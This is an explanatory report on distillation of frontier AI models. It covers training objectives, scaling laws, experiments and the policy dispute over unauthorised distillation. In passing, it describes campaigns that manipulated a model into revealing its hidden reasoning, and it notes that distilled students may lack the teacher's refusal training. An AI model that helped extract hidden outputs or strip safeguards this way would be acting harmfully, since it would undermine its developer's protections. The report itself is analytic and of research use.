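# Distillation of frontier AI models: how it copies capability, what hardware does to its cost, and what it means for protecting model weights

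## What distillation is and how it differs from copying a model

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have long used it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It has become a security question because a company that can buy access to a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) can save the text it produces and train its own model on that text, without ever having a copy of the original. The student is a separate model, so its builder can choose a size and design to suit the available chips, including chips on which the teacher would run badly or not at all.

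### Models, weights and training

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, units that are often only part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are the billions of numbers that drive this computation. Training sets them, and they are stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. "Hardware specificity" is the degree to which a model runs, or runs cheaply, only on particular chips, and it varies from model to model.

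*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides training into two phases. In pretraining, the model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict what comes next in enormous datasets, which include much of the public internet. Post-training then refines the model, mostly by two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a smaller set of especially good solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts hard problems itself, and a reward for each success shifts the weights towards whatever worked.

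A grader, human or automated, has to decide whether a model has succeeded at a task. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes almost no intelligence, but a grader must be very capable to check that a model has moved an entire codebase into another programming language with every interconnected feature intact. CNAS points out that someone else's frontier model can do this grading.

Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. This training is a safeguard, as are the filters that a company runs around the model to block such requests.

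### A thousand problems

Suppose a developer has a thousand mathematics problems and a paid account with a company that sells access to a large model. The developer sends the model each problem and saves its solution. Companies report campaigns of this kind in exchanges, where one exchange is a request and its response. If each solution is 500 tokens long, a thousand exchanges yield half a million tokens of worked mathematics.

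The developer then fine-tunes a small model on the pairs of problem and solution, gradually adjusting its weights until it would write roughly the teacher's solution when given the same problem. Afterwards, the developer tests the small model on problems that neither model saw during the exercise. If it now solves some that it used to fail, it has gained some ability from the teacher. The teacher's weights did not change, since distillation requires no modification of the teacher, according to a University of Virginia course page. In this example, the file containing those weights also stayed on its owner's servers.

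What the student can learn depends a good deal on how much of its working the teacher shows. The student's developer could perhaps have found final answers in a textbook, but a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, also shows the student how to reach them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published by an industry body of large AI developers, explains that this is why developers usually hide the full trace from customers and why people who want to distil a model try to extract it. They may instruct the model to write out its reasoning, or give it a draft chain of reasoning and ask for a critique.

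The teacher's output probabilities carry even more information than its text. When the teacher wrote "7", it had computed a probability for every possible token, such as 90% for "7", 6% for "9", and small amounts for the rest. In black-box distillation, a developer sees only the "7" and trains the student on the text that the teacher returns through a paid interface. In white-box distillation, a developer who has the teacher's weights or its full output probabilities trains the student on the probabilities for all the tokens. Developers mostly do this with their own models or with models whose weights are public.

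The word "distillation" originally mostly meant white-box distillation. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal commentary, traces how the term came to include training on plain text, training on reasoning traces, and using a frontier model as a judge during reinforcement learning. In on-policy distillation, for instance, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores or corrects them, so the student never copies a solution.

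This definition is so wide that some cases are hard to classify. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, describes one in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. A team uses a GPT model to produce a first batch of examples, trains a small specialised model on them to turn PDFs into clean text, runs that small model over a large number of documents, and trains a new language model from scratch on the result. Lambert leaves open whether the new model is distilled from GPT. Under a strict reading of the definition, only the PDF converter is, though the new model clearly depends in part on GPT's ability.

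### Weights, outputs and methods

Three different things can pass from one AI developer to another, and arguments about "stealing a model" tend to run them together.

A model's weights are the model itself. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 organisations signed, describes what people can do with weights that a developer has published: download, inspect and modify them, and run them on their own machines. The signatories also concede that a developer cannot take published weights back, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Someone who commits weight theft, which means copying a secret file of weights without permission, can do the same things with the copy. The thief gets all of the model's skills, including ones they never thought to ask about. The copy also includes the safeguards that training put into the weights, though the thief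 can try to train those away, and it lacks the filters that run on the owner's servers. It still needs the hardware that the original needed. A file built for a large cluster of one company's chips is not much use to someone with a few of another company's, until somebody does the engineering to move it or uses the stolen model as a white-box teacher for a smaller one.

Someone who has only a model's outputs gets text and must supply everything else: a base model to train, the computing power to train it, and the judgement about what to ask. The Frontier Model Forum names two of the limits on distillation, the number of outputs that the distiller can obtain and the compute available for training on them. In the example above, a student trained on a thousand mathematics solutions has learned nothing directly about chemistry or writing contracts. Distillation produces a new model with its own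 weights and possibly a different architecture, and it resembles the teacher in some areas more than others. But distillation doesn't require breaking into any systems, and the student can be whatever size its builder can afford to run.

Methods are the knowledge of how to make such a model, including which data to collect, how to build the training problems, and which techniques work at scale. They spread through published papers, employees who change jobs, and industrial espionage, which CNAS lists as a separate route from distillation. A developer who has the methods, and the chips and data to apply them, can build both this model and the next one. Neither the weights nor the outputs of a model directly reveal the methods used to make it. For example, half a million tokens of worked mathematics don't include a description of how the teacher model became good at mathematics.

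Reasoning traces show how a model solves a problem, but they don't reveal how the developer produced the model.

Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital thinks this gap holds distillers back. In an argument that Lambert relays, he says companies that rely on distillation to stay close to the frontier will never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off might help them in the long run. CNAS describes something closer to a feedback loop, in which a stronger base model gains more from reinforcement learning, those gains feed the next round of pretraining, and a developer that borrows outputs at each stage improves faster than it could alone. Both could be right about different uses of distillation. A team that fine-tunes on another model's solutions learns little about producing solutions, while one that uses another model to grade its own student's attempts is running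 reinforcement learning and presumably gets better at it.

### Why developers distil, and why they object

Most distillation is routine engineering. Frontier models are slow and expensive to run, most tasks do not need them, and a student can often do a narrower job at a fraction of the price. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, is one example. Meta wanted an assistant that could run on a person's own computer, with access to their files and messages, so the model had to fit in the memory of local hardware. According to Meta, as reported by IT-Online, it trained the small model on the outputs of its much larger Muse Spark by "logit distillation". Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities, so this is white-box distillation inside one company.

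The student, Muse Glimmer, has 30 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 60 gigabytes, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip as the practical minimum for running the model in that form. Meta also supplies compressed versions for consumer machines. Hugging Face's benchmark table compares Muse Glimmer with two rivals of similar size, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, but leaves out the teacher, Muse Spark, so it is hard to tell how much of the teacher's ability the student kept.

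Organizations also distill other companies' models with permission. CNAS mentions that OpenAI offers business customers tools for making custom-trained versions of its models, and that the Allen Institute used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. Distillation without clear permission is also common. The large providers' terms generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, but Lambert reports that this rule has mostly gone unenforced. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

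Distillation makes a company's products cheaper, but it also makes the company's lead harder to keep. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that a competitor can use it to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently. CNAS adds that American companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights, and that distillation bypasses those defences because a distiller doesn't need the weights.

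The other complaint concerns safety. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both warn that a student may pick up dangerous abilities without the teacher's safeguards, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, also presents distillation as a safety issue. The worry seems reasonable, because a distiller chooses what to ask the teacher for and usually doesn't ask for refusals. The companies' warnings don't establish that safeguards fail to transfer, but experiments can test whether they do.

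### What to call it

Word choice is part of the dispute over distillation. Anthropic writes of "attacks" and "illicit" distillation, while the Frontier Model Forum prefers "adversarial". In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, called distillation a legitimate and useful research technique but described the Chinese companies' use of it as "malicious". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further in a post quoted by TechRadar and talked of sanctions for distillation attacks that become "IP theft".

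Lambert calls "distillation attacks" a horrible term because it taints a technique that universities and small companies depend on. In Lambert's view, the wrongdoing is the use of fake identities and of tricks that get a model to reveal what its developer meant to hide, which are already called jailbreaking or abuse. Sokhansanj objects to "theft" because distillers take neither weights nor source code, only the sort of output that any customer could get. Sokhansanj allowed in July 2026 that the case would change if distillers were obtaining full hidden reasoning traces, but saw no evidence that they were. Some evidence appeared that September, when OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who manipulated the model to extract its hidden reasoning, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

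OpenAI and CNAS define adversarial distillation differently. OpenAI defines it as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. CNAS uses the term only for extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or entities under that adversary's jurisdiction. An American start-up that distilled a rival's model at scale without permission would meet OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's.

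Commercial interest explains some of this, but less than one might expect. The signatories of the Nvidia letter, many of whom build or sell open models, asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined them within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), while Anthropic did not. "Unauthorised distillation" is a more neutral phrase for distillation that breaks the terms set by the teacher model's owner. It leaves open whether those terms are fair and whether breaking them is a crime.

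### What different kinds of evidence can answer

The most direct way to measure how much unauthorised distillation improves a model would be to train the same model twice, once with the other model's outputs and once without. According to CNAS, nobody outside the companies can do this, because outsiders lack access to the base model, the private training data and the distilled data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The available evidence is therefore indirect and of several kinds.

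- Controlled experiments come closest to the ideal. Researchers who control the student's training can hold everything else fixed, and so can measure how much ability passes across, and whether safeguards pass with it. The catch is scale, since a result from a small model may not hold for a frontier one.
- Engineering measurements show whether a given model runs on a given chip, how fast, and with how much memory. They can tell us what a smaller student gains in choice of hardware. They are silent on how the student came by its abilities.
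- Cost estimates address what distillation saves. They are only as good as their assumptions about the price of tokens, chips and failed attempts.
- Records of real campaigns, mostly from the companies that sell the teachers, can establish who asked for what and how often. They do not show what the training achieved. Chinese models do better on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles, for example, which is what one would expect if their makers had distilled those skills. CNAS admits that one would expect the same if they had merely spent their own effort there.
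- Tests of defences ask whether a countermeasure makes a student worse, or a distiller easier to catch, and at what price to honest customers. A defence that beats the methods its designers tried may still fall to one they did not.
- Threat analysis and law compare copying outputs with stealing weights: what each route demands of an adversary, what it delivers, and which rules it breaks. This is argument more than measurement, and it leans on all the rest for its facts.

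## How a student learns from a teacher: methods and theory

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from a target. In ordinary training the target is text that people wrote, while in distillation it is the teacher's probabilities, its text, or its evaluation of the student's own output. The type of target determines what access to the teacher a distiller needs and how much the student can learn from each token.

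### Soft targets and temperature

Distillation is older than large language models. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil showed that one small model could learn much of what an ensemble, a group of models with pooled predictions, had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built on that work and gave the technique its name. Caruana's group had trained the small model to match the large one's logits, while Hinton's team trained it to match softened probabilities. A thesis from the same year, *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), describes the two methods as similar in principle, and in one limit they are the same.

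A model turns its logits z into probabilities p with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. An image classifier given a photo of a BMW might compute a logit of 4 for "BMW", 2 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At temperature 1 the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 63.0, gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Temperature 2 halves the logits first, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The order stays the same, but the unlikely answers get more probability.

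An ordinary label would only identify the picture as a BMW. The teacher's output also gives "garbage truck" about seven times the probability of "carrot", which is information about what trucks and carrots look like. In a handwriting example from Hinton and colleagues, one 2 might have a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while for another 2 those odds are reversed. A student trained on these probabilities learns which 2s look more like 3s and which look more like 7s.

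They also removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected its bias against answering "3". It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to pictures of other digits.

The loss that does this is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q, both at temperature T:

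C = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Write z for the student's logits. Then log qᵢ = zᵢ/T − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), and since the teacher's probabilities add up to 1, the loss equals −Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ/T + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). Differentiating with respect to a single logit gives:

∂C/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T

Training therefore raises a logit when the student's probability is below the teacher's and lowers the logit when the student's probability is above. Suppose an untrained student gives each of the three objects a probability of one third. At temperature 2, the gradients are −0.166 for "BMW", +0.044 for "garbage truck" and +0.122 for "carrot". One training step thus lowers the "carrot" logit nearly three times as much as the "garbage truck" logit, whereas training on a plain label would lower both equally.

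Temperature matters because a probability of one in a million has almost no effect on the loss. Raising T makes such numbers large enough to count. When T is much larger than the logits, exp(z/T) is roughly 1 + z/T. For N classes with logits centred on zero, and with v for the teacher's logits, the gradient becomes approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²). Two things follow. At high temperature, distillation amounts to matching logits, which is the older method. And the gradients shrink as 1/T², so a developer who also trains on the true labels has to multiply the soft part by T² to keep the balance:

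L = (1 − λ) · [loss on the true label, at temperature 1] + λ · T² · [loss on the soft targets, at temperature T]

A language model makes such a prediction for every token, and the same loss applies to each one. High temperatures seem to help less with language models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that temperature 1 worked best for students of every size they tried. They argue that text usually has many valid continuations, so the teacher's probabilities are already spread out and the student does best to copy them unchanged.

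Soft targets give the richest signal per token of any method, but they require white-box access. Busbridge and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, so the teacher supplied 32,168 probabilities for each token of text. Storing them all would take about 129 kilobytes per token, or roughly 260 petabytes for two trillion tokens.

### Training on the teacher's text

Black-box distillation has to do without those probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out how to distil from text alone, using translation models. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probability for every complete answer y to a question x, which means minimising:

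−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x), summed over all possible answers y

The number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so this sum is too large to compute. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single answer, the best the teacher could find by beam search, a procedure that keeps several promising partial sentences at each step. The loss becomes −log q(ŷ|x), where ŷ is that answer. This is the ordinary training loss on a dataset written by the teacher. The method is to train a teacher, run it on the questions, and train the student on its answers.

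The approximation worked even though the chosen answer carried, on average, only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in the German–English experiments. The student translated ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

This method needs only black-box access, but it gives the student less information. From each token of text, the student learns only which of 32,168 options the teacher picked, at most 15 bits of information. A distiller can recover some of the missing information by asking the same question repeatedly because, as Kim and Rush note, the average loss over answers sampled from the teacher equals the full sum. But rare alternatives take many samples to appear. A token with a probability of 6% appears about once in 17 samples, while an alternative with a one-in-a-million chance takes about a million.

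Training on reasoning traces uses the same loss on longer text. Each token gives no richer a signal, but the student gets many more tokens. If a problem's answer is "42", the answer alone gives the student one or two tokens to learn from, while a full trace can give thousands. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) describes distillation from the long traces of strong reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, as the main approach for small students. Black-box access is enough for this method only if the distiller can obtain the traces.

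All of these methods share a weakness when the student trains on text that someone else wrote. The student learns how to continue from a correct start, but at run time it has to continue from its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, the teacher's proof doesn't show how to continue from there. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the problem to a 2011 result about imitation learning, which showed that in the worst case the total error from small copying mistakes grows with the square of the task's length.

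### On-policy distillation

The remedy is to let the student write and have the teacher mark each token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, set out the general form, which they call GKD. The student answers a question. The teacher then processes that answer and computes, at every position, its own probabilities for the next token. The developer updates the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at those positions, and the cycle starts again with fresh answers. The loss is:

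L = (1 − λ) · [average of D(p‖q) over fixed answers] + λ · [average of D(p‖q) over the student's own answers]

D is a divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the tokens of an answer. The student learns entirely from a fixed dataset when λ = 0 and entirely from its own attempts when λ = 1.

The usual divergence is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, and its direction matters:

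Forward: KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Reverse: KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p)

Suppose the teacher assigns probability 0.49 to each of two good continuations and 0.02 to a bad one, and the student is too small to copy this exactly. The student could concentrate on one good continuation, with probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, or give all three a probability of one third. Forward KL is 1.24 for the concentrated student and 0.32 for the even one, so minimising it favours covering both good continuations, even though the bad one also becomes more likely. Reverse KL favours the concentrated student, at 0.58 compared with 0.68, even though that student nearly always omits the other good continuation.

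GKD also allows a compromise, the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(β) = β · KL(p‖m) + (1 − β) · KL(q‖m), where m = βp + (1 − β)q

The generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like forward KL when its parameter β is near 0 and like reverse KL when β is near 1. Unlike either, it is always finite. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice of divergence depended on the task.

Many developers now use a simpler version of the reverse form, which treats the teacher's opinion as a reward for each token the student writes. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, give it as:

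rₜ = log p(yₜ) − log q(yₜ)

If the student writes "9" with probability 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the reward is log(0.06/0.30), about −1.6, and the student becomes less likely to write "9" there. If the student writes "7" with probability 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.90, the reward is about +0.4.

The teacher gives a graded score to each token the student writes, so the training covers text where the student needs correction. To get these scores, someone has to run the teacher on the student's text and read off its probabilities. That requires either the teacher's weights or an interface that scores text supplied by the customer.

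Another limitation of the per-token reward is that a negative value discourages what the student wrote without identifying a better token. Song and Zheng point out that an alternative gets hardly any direct correction if the student gives it almost no probability. A student that has never seen a fact will rarely generate it by chance, so the teacher can rarely reward it. This may explain a result in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026). Students trained with reverse KL learned new ways of combining facts they already knew but very few new facts, and forward KL restored much of the missing transfer.

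Several groups have tried to get the benefits of on-policy distillation from a teacher that returns only text. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, list the substitutes: scores against a rubric, rewards from a second model that learns to tell the student's outputs from the teacher's, and the teacher's own continuations of text that the student began. Most give one score per attempt or per turn. In their own method, the student may ask the teacher for advice during a task. The developer saves the attempts that succeed with help, then has the student try the same tasks alone. A copy of the student, with the successful attempt in its context, scores every token of the new attempt. This narrows the gap between white-box and black-box distillation, because the student gets a signal at each token from a teacher that supplies only conversation, though the scores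 come from a model no larger than the student.

### The teacher as grader or task writer

Reinforcement learning trains the student to maximise its average reward r(y), where y is a whole attempt. A teacher can take part without supplying anything for the student to imitate.

A teacher can grade a student's attempt as pass or fail. This requires only black-box access to the teacher, but the grade carries at most one bit of information, which is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token for a 10,000-token attempt. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a student that wrongly answers "21" to an arithmetic question. The student learns that "21" is wrong, but not whether it used the wrong order of operations or made a calculation error.

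As a task writer, the teacher produces problems, perhaps with reference answers or test programs. The reward comes from running the tests, so the teacher gives no signal about the student's tokens. But the student can attempt a good problem any number of times. Neither role requires the teacher to reveal its reasoning trace, so a company that hides its traces does little to prevent either use.

Developers can also combine rewards with on-policy distillation. Agarwal and colleagues maximise (1 − α) · [average reward] − α · [average divergence from the teacher], which trains the student to succeed at the task while staying close to the teacher's way of writing.

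### The capacity gap and the distillation scaling law

The best teacher often doesn't produce the best student, because beyond some point a stronger teacher makes the student worse. This effect is known as the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues later fitted a formula to hundreds of training runs, with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion weights.

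They measured each model by its cross-entropy on ordinary text that it had not trained on, where lower is better. Write Lₛ for the distilled student's loss, Lₜ for the teacher's, and L₀ for the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same amount of text. N is the number of weights in the student and D the number of tokens it trains on. The law is:

Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) · [1 + (Lₜ/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

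The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. The right-hand side is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect copying. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so a student with unlimited size and training would match its teacher. The middle part depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student could have reached without a teacher. As the teacher improves, Lₜ falls but the copying penalty rises, and eventually the penalty rises faster than Lₜ falls. The teacher's size and training data enter only through Lₜ, and the older rule about teacher size is a special case of this formula.

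With the law's published constants, a student with 200 million weights trained on 128 billion tokens should reach a loss of 2.48 with a teacher whose loss is 2.4, 2.45 with a teacher at 2.2, and 2.48 with a teacher at 1.9. The best of these teachers therefore helps the student no more than the worst. The differences are about as large as the law's typical error of 1%, but the experiments also directly show the student's loss falling and then rising as the teacher improves.

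Busbridge and colleagues use a toy model to show how a better teacher can make a student worse. In it, the thing to be learned is a sum of many components, and each model can represent only the first few. The total size of the teacher's components is also limited, so a teacher that covers more of them has to shrink them all. The teacher's overall answer improves, but a student that can represent fewer components copies the shrunken versions and misses the rest. Large language models are more complicated, but the measured divergence between student and teacher did grow as teachers improved, which fits the idea that a strong teacher's predictions are harder to copy.

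The law also predicts when distillation beats ordinary training. On 4 billion tokens, the 200-million-weight student would reach a loss of 2.79 by itself and 2.58 with the teacher whose loss is 2.2. On 128 billion tokens, it would reach 2.48 by itself and 2.45 with the same teacher, so the advantage of distillation would shrink from 0.21 to 0.03. Ordinary training always catches up given enough data or computing power, and larger students need more of these before it does.

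The other condition concerns who pays for the teacher. If F(N) is the number of operations that a model with N weights needs to process one token, the total computation is roughly:

3F(N)D + F(Nₜ)D + 3F(Nₜ)Dₜ

Here Nₜ and Dₜ are the numbers of weights and training tokens for the teacher. The terms cover training the student, running the teacher, and training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that training the student directly is better for anyone who has to pay for the teacher's training and wants only one student. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses. The first condition holds for an unauthorised distiller, because another company has already trained the teacher.

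The law may not fully apply to such cases, because it describes pretraining on the teacher's full probabilities, with English web text. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for students that learn from the teacher's text, but they did not test this.

### What later work has changed

Later results support the capacity gap but contradict the idea that a teacher's loss alone determines how useful it is to a student, at least outside the setting of the original law.

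Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student of 1.7 billion weights with 24 different teachers. The teacher's loss predicted how much the student improved on text like the training data, but it predicted improvement poorly on other text and on benchmark questions, where some smaller teachers with higher losses helped more than larger ones. Teachers weaker than the student could also help, provided the developer made the real text count for more in training. The study also found the familiar pattern that training a teacher for longer can eventually make it less helpful. With a teacher of 8 billion weights, the student's gain on benchmarks peaked at 4.3% when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens and fell to 2.8% at 300 billion.

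The claim that ordinary training always overtakes distillation in the end assumes a supply of fresh text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that when data is scarce and computing power is plentiful, even distillation from a model of the same design can beat the best ordinary training.

On-policy distillation has a scaling law of its own. Bao and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights on mathematics problems. For teachers no larger than the student, they found:

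1 − G = 0.97 · N^(−0.30) · Nₜ^(0.27) · (1 − Gₜ)^(0.95)

G is the fraction of problems the student solves at its best, Gₜ is the fraction the teacher solves, and sizes are in billions of weights. The student's error rate is nearly proportional to the teacher's, and it falls by about a fifth when the student's size doubles. Because the exponent on Nₜ is positive, the smaller of two teachers with the same score produces a better student. Teachers larger than the student added little, and the smallest students did worse with them. But every student outscored any teacher smaller than itself. These results come from one run per pairing, all within one family of models.

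*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) found that a weaker teacher can train a student better than stronger ones. The student, a model with 9 billion weights, scored 7.1 out of 100 on hard programming problems. Ma trained it with three teachers: a version of the same model that reinforcement learning had improved to 14.7, and two other models that scored above 30. The improved version raised the student's score to 13.6. Both stronger teachers lowered it to below 4 and shortened the student's reasoning from more than 50,000 tokens per problem to about 1,500. The probability that a teacher gave to the student's own reasoning before training predicted whether training would succeed. Because the successful teacher was derived from the student, the experiment doesn't show whether an unrelated teacher that gave the student's reasoning as much probability would do equally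 well.

The problem also occurs, in a milder form, when students learn from reasoning traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that students of up to 3 billion weights did not consistently benefit from long traces or larger teachers, and did better with a mix of long and short traces. But *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the effect varies by task, and that where distillation works at all, a teacher much stronger than the alternatives is usually still the better choice.

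Better methods can also shrink the gap. In *SOD* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion weights did worse with a 14-billion-weight teacher than with a 4-billion-weight one under standard on-policy distillation. When the researchers made the teacher's marks count less at steps where they were unreliable, the student did better with the larger teacher.

The capacity gap does little to protect a frontier model's owner, because a distiller can work around it with a weaker teacher, shorter traces or a better weighting of the marks. The gap does make access to the strongest model on the market less useful for training a small student than one might expect. Nearly all of this work used students with fewer than 15 billion weights, so it is unknown whether the same holds for students with hundreds of billions.

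### Why the student can have a different design

The losses above use the teacher's probabilities, text or verdicts but not its weights, so the teacher can be built differently from the student. It could be an ensemble of ten models, as in one of Hinton and colleagues' experiments, or a network with twice as many layers as the student, as in Kim and Rush's. Hinton's team suggested that people had overlooked this kind of transfer because they tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights. If the knowledge is instead the mapping from inputs to outputs, any model flexible enough to reproduce that mapping can hold it, whatever chips it runs on.

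To compare probabilities token by token, the teacher and student must divide text in the same way. The student's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, might divide "distillation" into "distill" and "ation", while the teacher's divides it into "dist" and "illation". The teacher then has no single probability for the student's token "ation". Ma describes a workaround that maps probabilities between tokenizers through the bytes that their tokens share, but avoided the problem by using teachers with the student's own vocabulary. Even a mismatch in one token can cause problems. Ma cites research that traced overlong answers to a teacher and student that used different tokens to mark the end of a text. Distillation from plain text avoids these problems because the student's tokenizer splits the text again.

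An interface that returns only a short list of likely tokens can still give a student much of what it would learn from the teacher's full probabilities. When Busbridge and colleagues kept only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position, the student's loss rose by 0.11. Giving the real text 30% of the weight in the training objective brought the loss back to within 0.01 of the result with all 32,168 tokens. For on-policy training of a 1.7-billion-parameter student, *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) found that the top 16 tokens were enough.

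## Experiments on how much ability reaches the student

To measure how much ability passes from a teacher to a student, researchers test the student before and after distillation and give the teacher the same test. The three scores show how much of the gap the student closed, but not why. The student's score can also rise because training taught it to lay out its answers the way a grader expects, or simply gave it practice. A good experiment therefore also tests the same student after similar training without the teacher, but many experiments omit this comparison.

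### The imitation debate of 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on conversations with ChatGPT and reported that the resulting models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training students of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the students hardly improved on targeted tests of knowledge and coding.

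On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from Google searches, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20% before training. Training it on broad chat data lowered the score to 15%. Training it instead on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions raised the score to 27%, close to ChatGPT's own 31%. So imitation could transfer a narrow ability when the data included many examples of it. Broad chat data mostly taught the student to sound like ChatGPT, and raters mistook the style for ability.

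Two papers from early 2025 trained students on very different amounts of data. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from its R1 model. The student that started from Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 47.0%. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 1,000 problems with traces from a Gemini model, which raised its correct answers on the 30 AIME problems from 8 to 15. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected produced only one more correct answer.

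Several things had changed since 2023. The students now learned from long worked solutions to hard problems instead of finished chat replies. The tests covered the same kind of problem as the training data, and Qwen2.5 had seen far more mathematics in pretraining than the first LLaMA models. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already given their model the ability to reason and that the thousand examples activated it. This fits the 2023 result, since Gudibande and colleagues also concluded that the quality of the base model mattered most.

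### Format or ability?

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies defences, but it also measures what a small student gains from commercial models. The student was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and the commercial teachers were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The teacher in the main experiments was an open model with 7 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The tests were GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and the main experiments used about 5,000 training problems from each.

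| Training data for the student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini traces | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude traces | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT traces | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Traces from the open 7B model | about 57% | 15.17% |

The untuned student only continues text, so it presumably rarely gives an answer in the form that the grader accepts. That would explain its GSM8K score of 0.76%, which makes the gain look enormous. Meta's model card gives 77.7% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH for its own instruction-tuned version of the same model, with different prompts, so the low score can't mean that the student is unable to do school arithmetic.

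Training on questions and final answers should fix that. It also teaches the student to answer immediately, so the 3.43% is the score of a model that has learned the format but has to do several steps of arithmetic without writing them down. In the jump from there to more than 50%, the student has started to write out its working and may also have become better at the working itself. Showing the untrained student a few worked examples in its prompt, or training it on its own correct solutions, could separate these two changes, but the comparison includes neither test.

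Most of the GSM8K gain probably came from the student learning to write out its steps. If the teachers' mathematical ability were transferring, the stronger teachers should have produced better students, but the open 7B model produced students at least as good as those of any commercial model. A student of this size could still have improved, since Meta's version scores 20 points higher.

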